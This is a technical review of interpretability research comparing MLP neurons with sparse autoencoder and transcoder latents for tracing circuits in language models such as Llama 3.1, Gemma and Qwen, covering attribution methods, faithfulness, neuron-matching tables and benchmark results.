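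With Integrated Gradients, circuits of MLP activations still needed somewhat more units than circuits of SAE latents. A different attribution method, RelP, closed that gap. It computes gradients through a simplified copy of the model, in which attention weights, normalisation factors and part of each activation function stay fixed at their values for the given input. It also halves the gradient wherever two activations are multiplied, to avoid counting their joint effect twice. With RelP, a circuit of about 200 neurons, counting the same neuron at two tokens as two units, had near-perfect faithfulness and completeness in the original model.

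The results were similar in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and also when the researchers selected circuits without contrasting sentences. But all four tasks test one grammatical rule with sentences built from templates, so other behaviours may need much larger circuits.

A small circuit can still be hard to understand. In the circuit for "The secretaries near the cars", one neuron responds to plural nouns in several languages, which fits the task. But the neuron with the highest score at the last noun is positive for the English "it" and negative for various Russian nouns and pronouns, and another neuron's automatic description mentions production processes in the chemical industry.

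### What a random rotation would show

Arora and colleagues hypothesize that the privileged basis makes circuits smaller in the MLP's activations than in its outputs, but activations and outputs also differ in other ways. Each MLP in Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 activations and only 4,096 output coordinates. The extra coordinates wouldn't shrink a circuit whose effect was spread evenly, but they give features more room to have their own neurons. The activations also come earlier in the computation, before a matrix mixes all 14,336 of them into every output coordinate.

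To a first approximation, a layer's attribution scores have the same total whether they are computed for its activations or its outputs, but the number of coordinates that share this total differs. If the activations change by Δa, the output changes by VΔa, where V is the mixing matrix. If g is the gradient at the output, both sets of scores add up to g·VΔa.

Randomly rotating the MLP activations after the activation function and multiplying V by the reverse rotation would separate these explanations. The layer's width, its position in the computation, and the model's outputs would all stay the same. If circuits of rotated units were about 100 times larger than circuits of neurons, the neurons' axes would explain the gap. If they stayed small, the layer's width or position would be the better explanation.

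In an extreme case, the circuit would grow. Suppose only one neuron in a layer changes between the two sentences, and only that neuron affects the verb. A circuit needs one unit from this layer before the rotation. The rotation divides the neuron's effect among all 14,336 units in proportion to the squares of random weights, so recovering 90% of the effect then takes roughly the 6,400 units with the largest shares. Real circuits involve many neurons, so the change in their size is harder to predict.

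Arora and colleagues don't report this control. They show that attribution scores vary more among MLP activations than among other units, and that the highest-scoring activations occur throughout the model, whereas the highest-scoring MLP outputs are concentrated in the last two layers. These patterns help explain why the circuits are smaller, but they don't establish that the privileged basis is the cause. Bau and colleagues' rotation of a layer in AlexNet makes the hypothesis plausible, since it made single units much harder to interpret without changing the layer's size or position. However, they measured matches between units and labels rather than the size of circuits.

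### The case for learned features

Many researchers trace circuits through transcoders instead of neurons. A transcoder is built like an SAE, but it reads an MLP's input and learns to reproduce the MLP's output with a few active latents. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) argue for this approach in *Circuit Tracing*, writing that neurons are often polysemantic and that this has been a major obstacle to understanding language models.

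They use cross-layer transcoders, in which each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. This makes circuits simpler, because one latent can replace a chain of similar latents in successive layers. When they replaced every MLP in an 18-layer model with its reconstruction, the altered model's top next-token prediction matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test prompts were ones the original model had answered correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

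Because the match is so imperfect, the researchers added the reconstruction errors back in when they studied a particular prompt, and held the attention weights and normalisation factors fixed. The altered model's outputs then match the original's exactly, but it may still reach them in a different way. To check, they changed individual latents and compared the effects with those predicted from the circuit. The effects generally matched the predictions, with some deviations.

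Ameisen and colleagues also tried keeping only neurons whose activation exceeded a threshold. These neurons did worse than transcoders at reconstructing MLP outputs and at preserving the model's predictions. Arora and colleagues object that this doesn't test neuron circuits, because it keeps the most active neurons, which may have little to do with the answer, rather than those with the highest attribution scores.

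The disagreement is narrow, since Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their method also works with MLP neurons and can still produce useful insights. They consider transcoders worth training because the resulting circuits are smaller and easier to interpret.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Arora and colleagues tested whether they could use neurons to reproduce a result that Lindsey and colleagues had obtained with cross-layer transcoders. A model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas might have memorised the answer, or it might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. Lindsey and colleagues found latents for the intermediate steps.

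For the same question in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, RelP selected 257 neurons. Arora and colleagues picked out 23 whose automatic descriptions, by Choi and colleagues, were particularly meaningful. These 23 fell into the six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in a different model: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

They then multiplied each group's activations by a constant between −4 and 4. For five of the six groups (all but "state"), this changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the label. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states.

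Neuron 8079 in layer 23, part of the "say a capital" group, had a similar role across 50 such questions. Its description was "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals". Rescaling this neuron alone changed the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from Austin to Texas, in most cases.

This is good evidence that some neurons have an interpretable role in a computation, because the researchers predicted the effect from the description and then tested the prediction. It is weaker evidence about the circuit as a whole, since they chose the 23 neurons by hand and left the other 234 uninterpreted. Arora and colleagues admit that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

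### Transcoders that rediscover neurons

Tracing through neurons and through transcoder latents may give similar circuits because many latents are close copies of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for such copies in 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models (*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, 2026).

These models use gated MLPs, in which each neuron computes two numbers from the input, g and u, each with its own weight vector. The neuron's activation is σ(g)u, where σ is a smooth relative of ReLU. When g is large and positive, σ(g) is close to g, so the activation is roughly gu. It is then strongly positive if u is large and positive, and strongly negative if u is large and negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treat each neuron as two units, one for each sign. The input direction is the sum of the two weight vectors for the positive unit and their difference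 for the negative unit.

A latent matches a neuron if its encoder vector has a cosine similarity above a threshold with one of these input directions, and its decoder vector has a cosine similarity above the same threshold with the neuron's output vector. The table gives the share of active latents that match a neuron. The first column of percentages is for one layer two-thirds of the way through the model, with a threshold of 0.6. The other columns are averages over each half of the model, with a threshold of 0.7.

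| Model | Two-thirds of the way through | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 57.9% | 27% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 63.8% | 22% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.7% | 12% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 82.8% | 22% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.1% | 26% | 14% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 57.7% | 46% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.9% | 24% | 34% |

Matches are usually more common in the second half of the layers, although Qwen 3 1.7B is an exception. In the layer two-thirds of the way through, the share of matches rises with the size of the Gemma model, but the averages for the second half do not rise steadily. Matching latents make up a much smaller share of the dictionary than of the activity, because they are active more than ten times as often as other latents. In that layer of Gemma 3 4B, they are only 8.9% of the dictionary.

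A transcoder is trained only on the vectors that enter and leave the MLP, neither of which has a privileged basis. If someone stored the neurons' activations in rotated axes and adjusted the next matrix to compensate, the training data would stay the same and the transcoder would learn the same latents. The matches between latents and neurons must therefore come from the directions along which the activation functions act, since each neuron contributes one term to the MLP's output. This is strong evidence that neurons are real parts of the computation and not just a convenient way to store it.

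This is weaker evidence that people can interpret the neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained an ordinary MLP, without a sparsity penalty, to imitate one of Gemma 3 4B's MLPs. With the same number of neurons as the original, it recovered 72.6% of the original neurons at the 0.7 threshold. Copying neurons is apparently a good way to imitate an MLP, whether or not people can interpret them.

The researchers found matches even when they trained SAEs on the MLP output alone. About 4% of latents matched a neuron's output direction at a looser threshold of 0.5, and these accounted for 19% of activity. Dictionary learning thus found some of the directions that the neurons write to, although the MLP output has no privileged basis.

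### Which latents recur

As with SAEs, two transcoders that start from different random weights learn partly different latents. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B. When each transcoder had about 32,000 latents, 9,800 appeared in both, and 78% of those matched a neuron. When each had a million, 32 times as many, only 22,000 appeared in both, and 48% of those matched a neuron.

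One reason for the instability is that many of the latents in these transcoders that didn't match a neuron had hardly moved from their random starting directions. The median cosine between their starting and final encoder vectors was 0.48, compared with close to zero for latents that did match a neuron.

The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that only latents matching neurons correspond stably to something in the MLP. Results for another type of transcoder contradict this. In a JumpReLU transcoder with 262,000 latents, about 67,000 recurred but only 13,000 matched a neuron, so at least four in five of the stable latents didn't match one. Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge that they can't explain these latents.

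They also compared how MLPs and transcoders respond to small changes in their input, by calculating the matrix of slopes between input and output for each token. In one late layer of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's matrix had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the MLP's. The latents that matched neurons gave the same similarity on their own, while the others gave about 0.05. So most latents that don't match a neuron help to reproduce the MLP's output without responding to changes as the MLP does. Slopes describe only small changes, and the researchers didn't test larger interventions in this way.

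### Reconstructing the output and preserving predictions

Neurons may preserve a model's predictions better than transcoders do, even though they reconstruct the MLP's output less accurately. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in each layer, typically 32 to 128, and set the rest to zero. In Gemma 3 4B, this reconstructed the MLP output less accurately than always guessing its average. They then trained a linear map to correct the result. The neurons still reconstructed the output less accurately than the transcoders, but they kept the model's predictions closer to the original's, as measured by KL divergence. The same pattern appeared in the other models.

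They conclude that part of what transcoders reconstruct is irrelevant to the model's behaviour. The comparison favours the neurons, though, because the linear map was trained partly to reduce KL divergence, and the transcoders apparently had no similar training. The result shows that the most active neurons contain most of the information needed for the predictions, but not that transcoders would still be worse after the same correction.

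The transcoders did better on another measure. With 10 to 100 active units per token, circuits built from Google's transcoders for Gemma 3 accounted for more of the output than circuits built from the same number of neurons.

### Where transcoders are easier to interpret

Transcoders have a clear advantage over neurons for specific phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security", in the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B. For each pair, they found the single unit that best distinguished it from similar text, then checked whether the pair appeared in the text that most activated that unit. It did for 75.6% of pairs when the units were transcoder latents and for none when they were neurons. Probes could still detect the pairs very accurately from the neurons, so the information was present even though no single neuron was devoted to a pair.

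This advantage depends heavily on how the transcoder is trained. In Qwen 3 4B, the figure was 21.7% for a Matryoshka transcoder but only 2.6% for an ordinary TopK one. Neurons also did better in Gemma 4 26B, where 20.1% of the pairs had a matching neuron, perhaps because the model has many more neurons. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides each layer's neurons among many small MLPs and uses only a few of those MLPs for each token.

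In another test, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 was given ten excerpts that activated one unit and ten that activated another, and had to match a further excerpt to one of the two units. When the excerpts came from the strongest activations, the model did about as well with neurons as with transcoder latents. When they came from the whole range of activations, it did noticeably worse with neurons. This agrees with what Bricken and colleagues found.

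A transcoder can also separate meanings that share a neuron. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three relevant neurons are active in layer 22. One responds to both "red" and "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to similar-sounding fragments such as "ted". Shabalin and Piotrowski found transcoder latents that responded only to "red". One latent's decoder vector was roughly a weighted sum of four neurons' output vectors (cosine similarity 0.85, compared with 0.73 for the best single neuron). In this example, the concept is a combination of neurons in the privileged basis.

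For addition, the neurons themselves seem to be the important parts. Earlier work had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in layer 18, and removing them cut accuracy from about 94% to 23.6%. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 transcoder latents that write to the same part of the residual stream. Removing all 87 cut accuracy to 30.6%. Removing only the 63 that closely matched the neurons cut it to 75.2%, and removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect.

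### Neurons on a standard benchmark

In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) tested neurons on SAEBench, using either all of a layer's neurons or only the ten most active for each token. The table gives the accuracy of probes limited to a few units in a middle layer of each of two models.

| Units | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
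|---|---|---|
| SAE latents | 0.846 | 0.879 |
| Transcoder latents | 0.854 | not tested |
| All neurons | 0.827 | 0.876 |
| Ten most active neurons | 0.768 | 0.832 |
| Neurons of a randomly initialised model | 0.798 | 0.837 |

Neurons scored almost as well as learned latents, and Ye and colleagues report similar scores on the suite's other tests. But neurons from a model with random weights didn't score much lower, so this test measures little of what training added. It can't establish that neurons and latents describe equally well what the model learned.

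Neurons did better on absorption, which measures whether a simple concept, such as words beginning with S, is split among several units. In Gemma-2-2B, neurons scored 0.000, transcoder latents 0.025 and SAE latents 0.087, where lower is better. But the randomly initialised model scored 0.007, so units can score low without being meaningful.

Ye and colleagues also found that most transcoder latents had no close counterpart among the neurons, and they suggest that transcoders may introduce features that the MLP doesn't use. This is compatible with Shabalin and Piotrowski's finding, because the latents that match neurons are a minority of the dictionary but are active far more often than the rest.

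### Are the circuits consistent and specific?

A circuit may pass tests of faithfulness and completeness and still poorly describe how a model performs a task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested circuits for two further properties, consistency and specificity, across five models and six tasks, including addition and science questions. A circuit is consistent if the same units recur across examples of a task, and specific if removing it harms that task more than removing another task's circuit does.

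For each of 1,000 examples per task, the 10% of units with the highest attribution scores formed the example's circuit. The task's circuit consisted of the units in at least half of these example circuits. When the units were whole MLP blocks and attention heads, the task's circuit typically covered 88.6% of an example's circuit with one attribution method and 78.4% with another. When the units were neurons, it covered only about 4% with either method.

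Neuron circuits were much more specific to their tasks than circuits of blocks and heads. Removing a task's own neuron circuit reduced accuracy by 27 to 29 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. For blocks and heads, the difference was 5.4 points with one method and 0.7 with the other. The one clear exception among the neuron circuits was a task that requires the model to work out which of two people receives something, where removing the task's own circuit had no effect.

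The low consistency is a good reason not to treat a list of neurons from one prompt, such as the one about Dallas, as a general account of a task. But the 4% figure doesn't rule out a small set of neurons that stays the same across examples. In these models, 10% of the neurons is about 23,000 to 35,000, and 4% of that is roughly 900 to 1,400. If agreement in Llama 3.1 8B needs only about 200 neurons, most of the selected 10% could be irrelevant and change from example to example.

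In Gemma-2-2B, circuits of learned features (SAE latents) were only slightly more consistent than neuron circuits, and about as specific. The neuron circuits also depended heavily on the attribution method. For the same task, on average only 16% of the neurons that appeared in either of the two methods' circuits appeared in both.

### What each side recommends as a baseline

Arora and colleagues advise researchers to learn as much as they can from neurons before turning to learned features, and to compare every new dictionary-learning method with MLP neurons. Using neurons requires no extra training and leaves no reconstruction error to explain. Ye and colleagues also recommend neurons as a strong baseline.

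Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend keeping about the 64 most active neurons per layer and treating positive and negative activations as separate units. They advise against transcoders with fewer than four times as many latents as the MLP has neurons, which in practice rules out transcoders for mixture-of-experts models. When researchers do use a transcoder, they recommend focusing on latents that recur across training runs and are consistent with the MLP's computation.

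Ameisen and colleagues prefer cross-layer transcoders to thresholded neurons and single-layer transcoders, which they use as baselines. Their preference is easiest to justify in early layers and for very specific features, where Shabalin and Piotrowski also think transcoders may have an advantage.
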